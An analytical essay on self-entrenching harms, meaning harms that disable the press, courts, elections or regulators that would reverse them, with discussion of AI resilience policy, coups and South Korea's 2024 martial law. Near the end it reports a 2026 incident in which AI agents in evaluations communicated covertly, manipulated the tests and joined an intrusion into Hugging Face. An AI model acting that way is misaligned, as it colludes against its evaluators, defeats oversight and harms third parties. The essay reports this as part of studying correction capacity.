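# Harms that disable the institutions needed to reverse them

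## Recovery as a strategy against harm, and what it presupposes

When a contaminated medicine injures patients, the doctors who report the injuries, the laboratory that tests the drug and the court that orders compensation all keep working. Other harms disable the institutions that would correct them, as when a government dismisses the judges who were about to rule against it. Political scientists study such harms as coups and democratic backsliding, economists as regulatory capture and lock-in, and constitutional lawyers as entrenchment. All of them damage correction capacity, which is a society's ability to notice a harm, trace its cause, decide on a remedy, carry it out and keep it in place. A harm is self-entrenching if it lowers the correction capacity needed to reverse that harm. Such harms are a particular problem for anyone who plans to meet new dangers mainly by recovering from them,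 a plan that has prominent defenders in the debate over artificial intelligence.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

A society can reduce the risk from a dangerous technology through nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain it, or through resilience, the capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. For AI, nonproliferation means export controls on chips, licences for developers, or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens list resilience as one of four ways to govern new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm occurs, while liability and resilience apply afterwards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor adopt this scheme in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adding that resilience also requires a society to act early so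 that it can limit the damage later.

Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, Kapoor and Narayanan write in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because the core techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. Their example of resilience is the response to computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. Worms did billions of dollars in damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, hardening browsers and operating systems, and improving how they issued repairs, and they did this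 without governments rationing computers.

Nonproliferation relies on one chokepoint, so a single leak or a cheaper training method can defeat it. Resilience spreads the defences out, but it requires many bodies to do their jobs: legislatures must pass laws and find money, agencies must cooperate, and someone must run early warning systems and get the warnings to schools and hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the US federal government is not known for competence at this, after decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. The concession matters because a recovery strategy can work only as well as the institutions that carry it out, and some harms damage those institutions.

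Official work on AI resilience mostly leaves aside harms that disable the institutions needed for recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to shocks, with examples such as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups, and finds little concrete evidence that most of the measures work for AI. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators for a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope just after a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer run. They place state capacity and democracy under vulnerability, as background conditions. That seems reasonable for a cyberattack or an epidemic. It works badly when the shock hits the state itself, because the shock then changes those conditions too, and a one-time assessment, which is what Gandhi and colleagues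 say theirs is, would miss the change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem by listing the ability of societal institutions to recover from disruption as a goal in its own right.

Resilience nonetheless has funding and expert support. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million in grants close to completion. In a 2026 survey reported in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, most of the experts who answered wanted a coordinated "resilience infrastructure" led by institutions.

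### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience as the main defence against AI risk, as part of their view of AI as "normal technology". They hold that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that people can and should keep control of it as a tool. They argue that its effects on society will take decades because firms, professions and laws change slowly, however fast the models improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026) adds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves.

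*AI as Normal Technology* puts resilience first in policy and, with limited exceptions, rejects nonproliferation. It also ranks democratic backsliding, the decline of the free press and concentrated power above the catastrophic scenarios, if AI does turn out to be normal. In lecture slides of the same title, Narayanan calls protecting the foundations of democracy the best defence against catastrophic risks as well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe institutions as an important source of stability that nonetheless needs serious reform. Proponents therefore openly acknowledge that their approach depends on working institutions. The objection is that AI may damage the capacity to adapt on which this approach relies.

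### The recoverability test

One can judge that objection, or any plan built on recovery, by applying the recoverability test to each harm separately. The test is whether the means to undo the harm without unbearable sacrifice still work after it has happened and people have noticed it. The result doesn't depend on the size of the harm. An earthquake may kill thousands of people who can't be brought back, yet the country can still rebuild, investigate and change its building code. A small amendment to an election law can fail the test if it takes away the votes that would repeal it.

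American restrictions on encryption software were arguably a serious mistake, but they did not damage the courts that helped reverse them. Kapoor and Narayanan recount for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the government imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back.

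The words "bearable cost" are important because almost any arrangement is reversible in principle, if civil war or the shutdown of a power grid counts as a means of reversal. The test covers only means that a society could actually bring itself to use.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, reach a similar idea from engineering. They ask whether the people and organizations around an AI system keep errors "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable", and single out failures that weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught them. Their perspective piece contains no measurements, so it supports the concept but doesn't show how common such failures are.

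### Five steps of correction

"The means to undo it" is still vague. Correction breaks down into five steps, and different institutions usually perform each.

| Step | What has to happen | Institutions that usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone records the harm and makes it known | Press, statistical offices |
| Attribute | Someone establishes what caused it | Science, courts |
| Decide | People with authority choose a remedy | Elections, parliaments |
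| Act | Officials put the remedy into practice | Regulators, civil service |
| Enforce | Someone makes unwilling parties comply | Police, judiciary |

Accounts of AI risk tend to stop at the point where the sequence of correction starts. For example, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* traces five steps by which an AI system comes to negatively affect the world, and correction begins after the fifth.

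A road accident illustrates the steps. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Noticing was quick because local news covered the crash at once. Attribution was slower because Cruise held the footage, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. The full video showed what the taxi had done, and Cruise traced it to software that had misread the collision. The decision was in a sense already made, because the state legislature had told the department in 2012 to write rules for driverless cars, and those rules allowed it to suspend permits. It suspended Cruise's on October 24. Enforcement came in 2024, when federal prosecutors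 got Cruise to admit to filing a false report about the crash and to pay a $500,000 fine.

The accident did not weaken the newspapers, the department or the courts, so every step remained available even though the company had not been fully open. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo, and that the standing threat of revocation kept other companies in check.

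Correction can stall without anyone sabotaging it. The same Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. Problems can also go unnoticed. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model relied partly on doctors having already recognized the condition it was supposed to predict. It took measurement outside the company to show that the tool missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

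Because each step depends on the one before it, modest weaknesses compound. If every step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, recovery would complete all five steps for only about 59 harms in 100 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If one step always failed, recovery would never be completed. In practice, one institution can contribute to several steps. A court can bring facts to light as well as rule on them, and a newspaper that exposes a harm can also embarrass a regulator into acting. These overlaps give a society second chances, but they also mean that losing one institution can weaken several steps.

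### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper applied a version of the recoverability test to governments in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). According to *Who Should Decide?* (2010), Chapter 7 of the book disputes Plato's theory that the wise should rule, partly by replacing the question "Who should rule?" with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. The old question leads people to name the best candidate, such as the wise, the workers or the majority, but good and wise governments are hard to find and nobody can count on having one. In a much later restatement, republished in The Economist's *From the archives*, Popper still considered the question about institutions the fundamental problem of politics, and he saw the old question persisting in Marx and even among the anarchists.

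Political institutions can therefore be judged by whether they let people remove their rulers without bloodshed. Elections are the best-known method. The argument assumes only that voters can remove a government that has failed, not that they are wise. As quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*, Popper granted that democratic institutions are not "faultless or foolproof" and do not guarantee good policy. "Without bloodshed" serves the same purpose here as "bearable cost" in the recoverability test, since people can overthrow most tyrants if they are ready to die in large numbers.

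Popper drew the idea from science, where he thought knowledge grows because people criticize and discard mistaken theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his open society as one whose people and institutions share that critical spirit. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), drawing on social epistemology (the study of how groups come to know things), notes that criticism helps only where institutions give people openings to challenge a judgment and then respond to new evidence. A country whose newspapers expose scandals but whose government ignores them meets the first condition but not the second.

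A country that meets Popper's criterion today may not meet it after the next election, which matters a good deal for self-entrenching harm. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* considers what happens when voters remove leaders who believe in democracy. Their successors may not believe in it, and that peaceful change of government can then be the last. The criterion also covers only what rulers control. Voters may replace a government, but the new one may inherit a regulator run for the benefit of an industry, or an economy that depends on the thing that is harming it.

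### Where each kind of harm strikes

A coup, the illegal seizure of power by soldiers or others inside the state, damages a country's ability both to decide on a remedy and to enforce it. The plotters suspend parliament or cancel elections, and the police who should have defended the constitution now take orders from them. If the plotters also seize the broadcasters, they damage the country's ability to notice harm. In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power step by step, usually through legal means. They attack many of the same institutions as a coup does, but more slowly, and at each stage people can honestly disagree about whether any harm has occurred.

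Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. This can happen while elections and newspapers remain intact. Capture mainly damages the ability to act against a harm, since parliament may have passed a sound law that the agency does not apply. It also weakens the ability to attribute the harm to its cause when the agency depends on the industry for data and experts.

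Degraded public information disrupts the early steps of recovery, which are noticing a harm and attributing it. It also undermines the decisions that follow, because voters cannot punish those responsible for a failure if they never hear of it or blame the wrong party. Kasneci and Kasneci hypothesize a loop in which AI-generated material pollutes the information that later oversight relies on.

With dependence, everyone may know about the harm and agree on its cause, but deciding and acting are hard because the remedy means giving up something that people, firms or the state have come to rely on. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an extreme case "passive loss of control", in which over-reliance on AI for important decisions undermines human control. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how a society might get there, with organizations saving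 money by replacing staff with AI, no longer training successors, and in time losing the skills needed to maintain and govern the systems they depend on. For society as a whole this is a forecast, but the mechanism is clear. A parliament's vote to switch off a system achieves little if nobody is left who can do the work without it.

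## What makes a harm self-entrenching

Calling a harm self-entrenching is a causal claim. It requires evidence that the capacity to reverse the harm is lower than it would have been if the harm had not happened.

A harm is self-entrenching when it disables something that could have ended it. Suppose a minister takes bribes and spends part of the money on getting rid of the prosecutor who is investigating. That corruption is self-entrenching. If parliament had cut the prosecutor's budget a year earlier for unrelated reasons, the minister might escape just as easily, but the corruption would not have caused the weakness. The lost capacity also has to be relevant to ending that particular harm. An epidemic is self-entrenching if it kills the doctors and nurses who have to end it, but not if it only closes the courts for a month, even though that makes many other wrongs harder to correct.

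Self-entrenchment comes in degrees, because a harm can reduce the capacity to reverse it by a little or a lot. The recoverability test is whether the remaining means are enough to reverse the harm. A harm that weakens some institutions can still pass if the others are sufficient, and a harm can fail without weakening any institution.

### Irreversible, persistent and path-dependent harms

The extinction of an animal species is irreversible, but it isn't self-entrenching because it leaves society's ability to correct harms intact. Newspapers can report the loss, biologists can establish its cause and parliament can protect related species, but no institution can bring the species back. Human extinction is harder to classify because it also removes everyone who could correct anything, though it would be just as final if the institutions somehow survived. The distinction matters because prevention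 is the only useful response to physical irreversibility, while a society can also guard against a self-entrenching harm by protecting the institutions that would undo it.

Some harms last simply because people tolerate them. Levinson and Sachs (2015) point out in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that laws against homicide have survived because voters still want them, and that nobody would call this entrenchment. A town may likewise keep a dangerous speed limit for forty years because its voters like to drive fast. People die, but the local paper reports the crashes and the council could lower the limit at its next meeting. We can learn little from the harm's age about whether the town can still end it.

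Path dependence is harder to separate from self-entrenchment. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert defines it as economic outcomes depending on earlier outcomes, not just on current conditions. For example, more than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson, who built early British railways, was used to that width from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured broader track, but a new line benefits from matching its neighbours, and railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once.

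*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how an early lead can become permanent. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between techniques A and B. When neither has any users, someone who likes A gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and someone who likes B gets the reverse. Each technique's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who like B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Which technique gets that lead depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive.

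In a variation where all buyers have the same tastes, the inferior technique takes over the market. A is worth 10 to the first buyer, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adopters. B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 with every ten. Each new buyer therefore chooses A and nobody adopts B, although B would have been worth 31 after 90 adoptions, compared with 19 for A.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people with foresight and some way to coordinate would avoid this outcome. The owner of B could sell below cost to early buyers and earn the money back later. They argued that if nobody finds a way to make the switch profitable, switching probably costs more than it is worth. Puffert replied that the disputed cases typically involve poor foresight, since nobody knows how an untested technique will turn out. Arthur also found that rational expectations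 about later buyers' choices can make lock-in worse.

Liebowitz and Margolis rely on foresight and coordination, which are close to the noticing and deciding steps of correction. Path dependence makes switching less attractive, and Arthur doubted that ordinary taxes or subsidies would easily change the path, but people can still see the problem and a government can still order a change. A self-entrenching harm damages people's ability to foresee and coordinate, so even someone who shares Liebowitz and Margolis's confidence in markets has less reason to expect a remedy. Path dependence becomes self-entrenching when the harmful technique eliminates the skills or alternatives needed to replace it, as can happen with dependence on a harmful technology.

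### Formal and functional entrenchment

Levinson and Sachs define entrenchment most generally as political change becoming harder than it otherwise would or should be. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment. A party may redraw electoral districts in its favour, or a parliament may require a two-thirds vote to repeal a law. Functional entrenchment gets the same result through ordinary policy, by changing who has power or how difficult or expensive a reversal would be. Levinson and Sachs borrow the example of a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It cannot pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the concrete paths with gravel.

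In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply reduced the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, a mainstay of Democratic campaigns, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The Republican leader in the state senate said openly that the loss of union money would make it harder for President Obama to win re-election.

The American South of the 1930s and 1940s shows how formal and functional methods can replace each other. White conservatives controlled the region's Democratic Party partly through poll taxes, which kept most Black and many poor white citizens from voting. Unions began paying the tax for workers. In Huntsville, Alabama, a town of about 13,500 people, they paid it for 4,000 workers, and the conservative incumbent lost. Southern legislatures, meanwhile, passed laws against the unions. Texas forbade them to make political contributions or to charge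 dues beyond their reasonable needs, which ruled out a political fund. Voters might have ended disfranchisement, but these laws protected it by weakening the unions that were helping disfranchised citizens vote.

Levinson and Sachs describe two further functional methods. A government can change who belongs to the political community, for instance through immigration law or by admitting new states, or it can move decisions to a court, agency or international body more favourable to it. They complain that American public law condemns formal entrenchment and largely ignores the functional kind. If they are right, a self-entrenching harm that works through labour law or an agency's budget will attract less legal scrutiny than one that works through voting rules.

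The sociologist Paul Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, traces how such changes came about in the history of land ownership, slavery, constitutions and the welfare state. Krammer's review, *Entrenchment, Wealth, Power, and the Constitution of Democratic Societies*, lists Starr's mechanisms as deliberate "strategic" entrenchment, feedback that strengthens an arrangement over time, and cultural entrenchment, in which beliefs and social ties hold an arrangement in place. Starr uses the word neutrally, and in an interview with DiMaggio, *Democracy's Long Game*, he counts the rule of law and Social Security, the American public pension, among the things that can become entrenched. He also contrasts ordinary politics, where losers can try again, with politics in which a loss may last for a very long time.

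Entrenchment therefore covers much that is not harmful. Some self-entrenching harms also fall outside it, as Levinson and Sachs use the term. They deliberately take voters' preferences as given, however those preferences came about, and count only obstacles to what the present majority wants. Suppose a propaganda campaign persuades most voters that a factory's emissions are harmless. Nothing obstructs the majority, so there is no entrenchment in their sense, but the country has become worse at noticing a harm and tracing its cause.

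### How fast correction fades

Whether a self-entrenching harm becomes permanent depends on how quickly it damages the means of correction. The numbers in the following model are an illustration and do not come from data. Let r(t) be the correction rate t years after the harm begins. The share of cases still uncorrected at time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds).

A harm corrected at a constant rate of 0.3 a year persists for a while but does not entrench itself. Each uncorrected case has about a 26% chance of being corrected within the next year, and 5% of cases remain after ten years.

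If the harm wears down the institutions that would correct it, the correction rate might start at 0.3 per year but decay as exp(−0.2t), halving about every three and a half years. The rate summed over all future time is then only 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so exp(−1.5), or 22%, of cases are never corrected. If the rate decays as exp(−0.5t), halving about every 17 months, the total is 0.6 and 55% of cases are permanent. Most of the eventual corrections happen in the first few years.

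| Correction rate per year | Uncorrected after 10 years | Uncorrected after 20 years | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.3 exp(−0.2t) | 27% | 23% | 22% |
| 0.3 exp(−0.5t) | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.3 exp(−0.2t) + 0.05 | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.3 exp(−0.5t) + 0.05 | 33% | 20% | 0% |

The last two rows add a separate route to correction that the harm cannot disable, such as a foreign court or a newspaper in exile. Its rate is only 0.05 a year, but it never falls, so every case gets corrected eventually, including those that otherwise never would be. The delay can still be terrible, since in the last row a fifth of cases remain uncorrected after twenty years.

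The extra route can also help more than strengthening the institutions under attack. With the faster decay and a starting rate doubled to 0.6, 30% of cases remain after ten years, slightly fewer than with the separate route, but the share never falls further. With the separate route, it falls to 20% after twenty years and continues to decline. This depends on the route being independent of the harm. If the harm weakens it too, some cases become permanent again.

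A falling correction rate does not always mean that some cases are permanent. For example, a yearly rate of 0.3/(1 + t), where t is time in years, falls slowly enough that its cumulative total grows without limit. About half of cases remain uncorrected after ten years and a quarter after a century, and the share keeps shrinking towards zero.

A falling reversal rate across many cases also doesn't prove that any of them entrenched itself. Suppose half the cases have a constant reversal rate of 0.55 per year and the other half a constant rate of 0.05. The average starts at 0.3 and drops to about 0.05 within ten years, because the cases that were easy to reverse have already been reversed. Anyone who studies whether democratic decline becomes harder to reverse over time has to account for this.

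### Hard cases

A popular constitution that works well is not a harm, even if it is very hard to amend. It may raise correction capacity by protecting elections and courts from whoever governs. This is true whether or not the constitution counts as entrenched, which lawyers dispute even for the US Constitution. Levinson and Sachs explain that the US Constitution is entrenched if the standard is majority rule, but perhaps not if the test is whether a rule is harder to change than it was to make, because the founders also needed supermajorities.

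A political system can protect a particular harm, as the American one protected slavery. Starr tells DiMaggio that slaveholders believed they needed national power to keep slavery going, and that in 1860 the money invested in slaves exceeded all US investment in railways and manufacturing. Slavery had produced the wealth and power that slaveholders used to defend it. It ended only through a civil war, so it failed the recoverability test, which requires that a harm can be reversed without unbearable losses.

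Whether a law that creates its own lobby is a self-entrenching harm depends first on whether it is a harm. Before Social Security, older Americans were neither politically active nor especially powerful. The programme gave them benefits to defend and the means to organize, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended, but most recipients would say it is not a harm. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is a better candidate. Congress exempted existing coal-fired plants from strict new standards, apparently without much thought, and the exemption created an interest group that later obstructed measures against pollution and climate change. The effect counts whether or not anyone planned it. This is a mild case because the exemption mainly damaged the ability to decide, while the press, the courts and elections went on working.

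Some harms strengthen the institutions that correct them. The computer worms of the early internet led software companies to harden their products, so the correction rate rose and the worms were not self-entrenching. Mixed cases are harder to classify. A government that closes newspapers makes its abuses harder to see, but it may also anger enough voters to lose the next election. Such cases are best judged by their net effect, counting the backlash only if it works through means a society could tolerate. Saint-Paul (2022), in *Book Review*, takes from Starr's book the idea that entrenchment explains why crises occur and sometimes turn into violent conflict. A harm that ends only through such a conflict was self-entrenching, even if strong institutions follow.

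### Two objections

One objection is that all policy entrenches itself, so the concept covers everything. Levinson and Sachs come close to this view. They write that nearly every political action constrains later decision makers, who inherit its wars, debts and roads, and that it becomes hard to say where entrenchment stops once one looks beyond formal rules.

The definition of self-entrenching harm is narrower because it concerns the ability to choose, not the range of choices available. A government that borrows heavily leaves its successor with less money to spend, but the successor can usually still find out what went wrong, change course and enforce the new policy. Policies also entrench themselves less reliably than the objection assumes. Patashnik and Zelizer, writing about President Obama's health-insurance and banking laws, argue that reforms remake politics only under certain conditions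 and that scholars have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies are. Social Security survived, for example, but many other New Deal programmes disappeared quickly.

This reply doesn't draw a sharp boundary. For example, a debt so large that the state can no longer pay its inspectors does damage the capacity to correct harms. The concept is still useful in such borderline cases as long as people say which step of correction has weakened and by roughly how much.

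The other objection is that calling a change a "harm" assumes it is bad, so "self-entrenching harm" might just mean a durable policy one dislikes. Wisconsin's Republicans presumably saw their union law as a reform, and many of their opponents would have welcomed an equally durable law that favoured unions. In the interview with DiMaggio, Starr advises progressives to think about how to make their changes last, while watching what the other side does to entrench its own power.

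It is best to judge whether a policy is harmful separately from whether it has weakened the institutions that could reverse it. People who disagree about the harm can still often agree on whether the policy has closed a newspaper, removed a judge or bankrupted an opposition group. Their disagreement is also a reason to care about such losses, because if nobody can be sure in advance which policies are mistakes, everyone has an interest in being able to find out and change course later.

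The separation does not always work. American Democrats say that voter-identification laws keep eligible citizens from voting, while Republicans say they prevent illegal voting. The definition cannot settle whether the laws damage or protect elections without evidence about whom they actually keep from voting. Some limits on future majorities, such as constitutional rights, are also worth having. A loss of correction capacity is therefore a strong reason to suspect a change, but it doesn't prove that the change was wrong.

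### The value of keeping options open

The ability to change course later has economic value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Society can preserve the land now and develop it later, but it can't undo development. When people can expect to learn more, this asymmetry gives preservation an added value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

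In an invented example, a new technology will turn out to be worth either 100 or −80, with equal probability. Adopting it now, irreversibly, has an expected value of 10. Waiting a year costs 5 but reveals which value is correct. Society then adopts the technology only if it is worth 100, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If waiting revealed nothing, society would adopt the technology anyway, and waiting would be worth only 10 − 5 = 5. The quasi-option value is the difference, 45 − 5 = 40. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value used in investment theory, which measures the net advantage of waiting over adopting now, here 45 − 10 = 35.

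The argument doesn't always favour delay. *Quasi-option value* (1987) points out that the net benefit of preservation is not always positive, even though quasi-option value is. If a year's delay meant losing 45 instead of 5, learning would still be worth 40, but adopting at once would be better.

Reversibility can also make early adoption sensible. If society can abandon a bad technology after a year at a total loss of 6, adopting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 6 = 47, slightly more than waiting. This example illustrates the case for resilience, which is that society can act, watch the results, and undo what goes wrong.

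The calculation assumes that someone will notice the failure and be able to act on it. If the bad version also disables the monitoring, so that society detects and reverses it only half the time, the expected value of adopting now falls to 50 − 0.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 80 = 28.5. Waiting is clearly better again, even though the technology is no worse and the loss from abandoning it is no greater. The standard setting in environmental economics has an irreversible action and a decision maker who keeps learning. With a self-entrenching harm, the action may be reversible in principle while the decision maker loses the ability to learn or to act.

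### Error-correcting capacity in AI research

Several 2026 papers apply similar ideas to AI. Kasneci and Kasneci think several failures weaken correction, including "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies. Months of satisfactory answers raise reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to lower it again. Kasneci and Kasneci also warn of human oversight that exists only on paper because the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine.

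Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, studies governments that depend on AI and cloud suppliers. Drawing on a review of 72 sources, Tran proposes that a society can learn collectively if it retains knowledge, passes it between institutions, protects people who raise serious challenges, authorizes corrections and keeps workable alternatives. Two of Tran's terms are especially relevant to self-entrenching harms. "Authoritative corrigibility" refers to whether evidence of a problem reaches a body with the power to require a response, and "retained option value" refers to whether a feasible alternative still exists. A ministry may have full legal authority over a service and still be unable to leave its cloud provider without rewriting software, moving large datasets and retraining staff. Tran finds that published indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank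 measure a country's resources but mostly do not measure correction or exit.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. It describes a "capacity cascade", in which repeated crises pull analysts and money away from long-term work until human institutions fall below a threshold from which recovery is no longer feasible. In Sahoo's simulations this takes 15 to 20 years, and standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions only delay it to between 25 and 35 years. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose and are not forecasts based on data, but they illustrate what happens when every safeguard relies on the same shrinking capacity. Sahoo's remedy includes prevention agencies with constitutionally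 protected budgets that crises cannot drain, which would add a separate route to recovery.

Such a route has to be independent in fact as well as in name. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* applies this to groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Agents that share an underlying model may share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The paper therefore recommends reviewers from different operators and model families who record their judgments before seeing one another's. It also describes an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorized way to communicate. They organized efforts to manipulate the evaluations, which were meant to reveal how they behave. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information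 about the evaluation system. People outside the evaluation could still discover and report what had happened, so the interference did not entrench itself.

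## Coups and self-coups

In a single night, a coup can disable most of the institutions that would reverse it. Powell and Thyne, the political scientists who built one of the main coup datasets, define coups as illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. In a self-coup, a leader already in office unlawfully seizes more power, usually by shutting down parliament or the courts. A self-coup is faster than executive aggrandizement and breaks the law more plainly.

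Peru has had a self-coup that succeeded and one that failed. President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress in April 1992 with the army's backing and stayed in office until 2000. President Pedro Castillo announced the same step in December 2022, but the army and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him that day.

### Why people go along with a coup

Fujimori and Castillo gave much the same order, but only Fujimori found enough people to carry it out. To explain such differences, Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts. Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which soldiers back the side they prefer. Each soldier wants to end up on the winning side, and which side wins depends on what the other soldiers do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing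 Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

A simple model shows how this can make people support a coup they oppose. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer c, and that helping a coup against their convictions costs b. If the officer thinks the plotters will win with probability p, helping them has an expected cost of (1 − p)c + b, while resisting has an expected cost of pc. Helping is cheaper when

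p > 1/2 + b/(2c).

With c = 10 and b = 2, the officer joins once the coup seems more than 60% likely to succeed. Other officers make the same calculation, so a belief that the coup will succeed or fail can be self-fulfilling. If losing were less dangerous, with c = 4, the threshold would rise to 75% because officers would be freer to follow their convictions.

Much the same applies to judges and civil servants. An official who refuses an unlawful order alone may lose the job, but a whole ministry that refuses is hard to replace. Each official therefore needs to know that the others also recognize the order as illegal and will act on it, which is why Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* connects Singh's argument to research on common knowledge.

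### How often coups succeed

About half of coup attempts succeed. In Powell and Thyne's data, 245 of 491 attempts between 1950 and 2024 succeeded, and Singh's data for 1950 to 2000 show a similar rate. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, the coup that removed Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez in April 2002 counts as a failure, because he was back in office within two days.

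The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% for coups that got under way, but 41% if the conspiracies count as failures. Neither figure gives the odds facing a randomly chosen group of plotters, since people mostly attempt a coup when they think they can win. The seven-day threshold for success also doesn't show whether a country later undid the coup.

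Datasets that follow Powell and Thyne's definition leave out self-coups, because nobody is trying to unseat the leader. The Cline Center's broader definition includes attempts to displace another branch of government. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that analyses coups and self-coups together, notes that research has concentrated on coups. The 50% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to self-coups, whose leaders start with formal command of the army and police.

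Coup attempts were most common in the mid-1960s and clustered again in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. They became rarer afterwards, but between 2020 and 2023 soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Singh argues in an essay listed in the Journal of Democracy's *News & Updates* that coups are not making a comeback but that norms against them are starting to erode. In his model, that erosion would give soldiers less reason to reject a coup, because they would no longer expect others to reject it.

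### South Korea's martial law

South Korea reversed a self-coup within hours, although punishing those responsible has taken years. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. People knew immediately about the harm and who was responsible, because Yoon had announced it himself.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances against the troops, and the Assembly voted to end martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Yoon's cabinet acted on the vote and lifted martial law before dawn.

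Enforcing the law against Yoon was harder because he used presidential security forces to resist arrest after the Assembly impeached him. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on April 4, 2025, and his liberal rival Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The court held that a president can commit this crime by making a constitutional body unable to work for a substantial period, even without abolishing it.

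Higher courts have upheld some of the convictions and revised others. In July 2026 the Supreme Court made a seven-year sentence for Yoon final, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. That case covered his resistance to arrest, his violation of cabinet members' right to deliberate, and a falsified proclamation meant to hide the violation.

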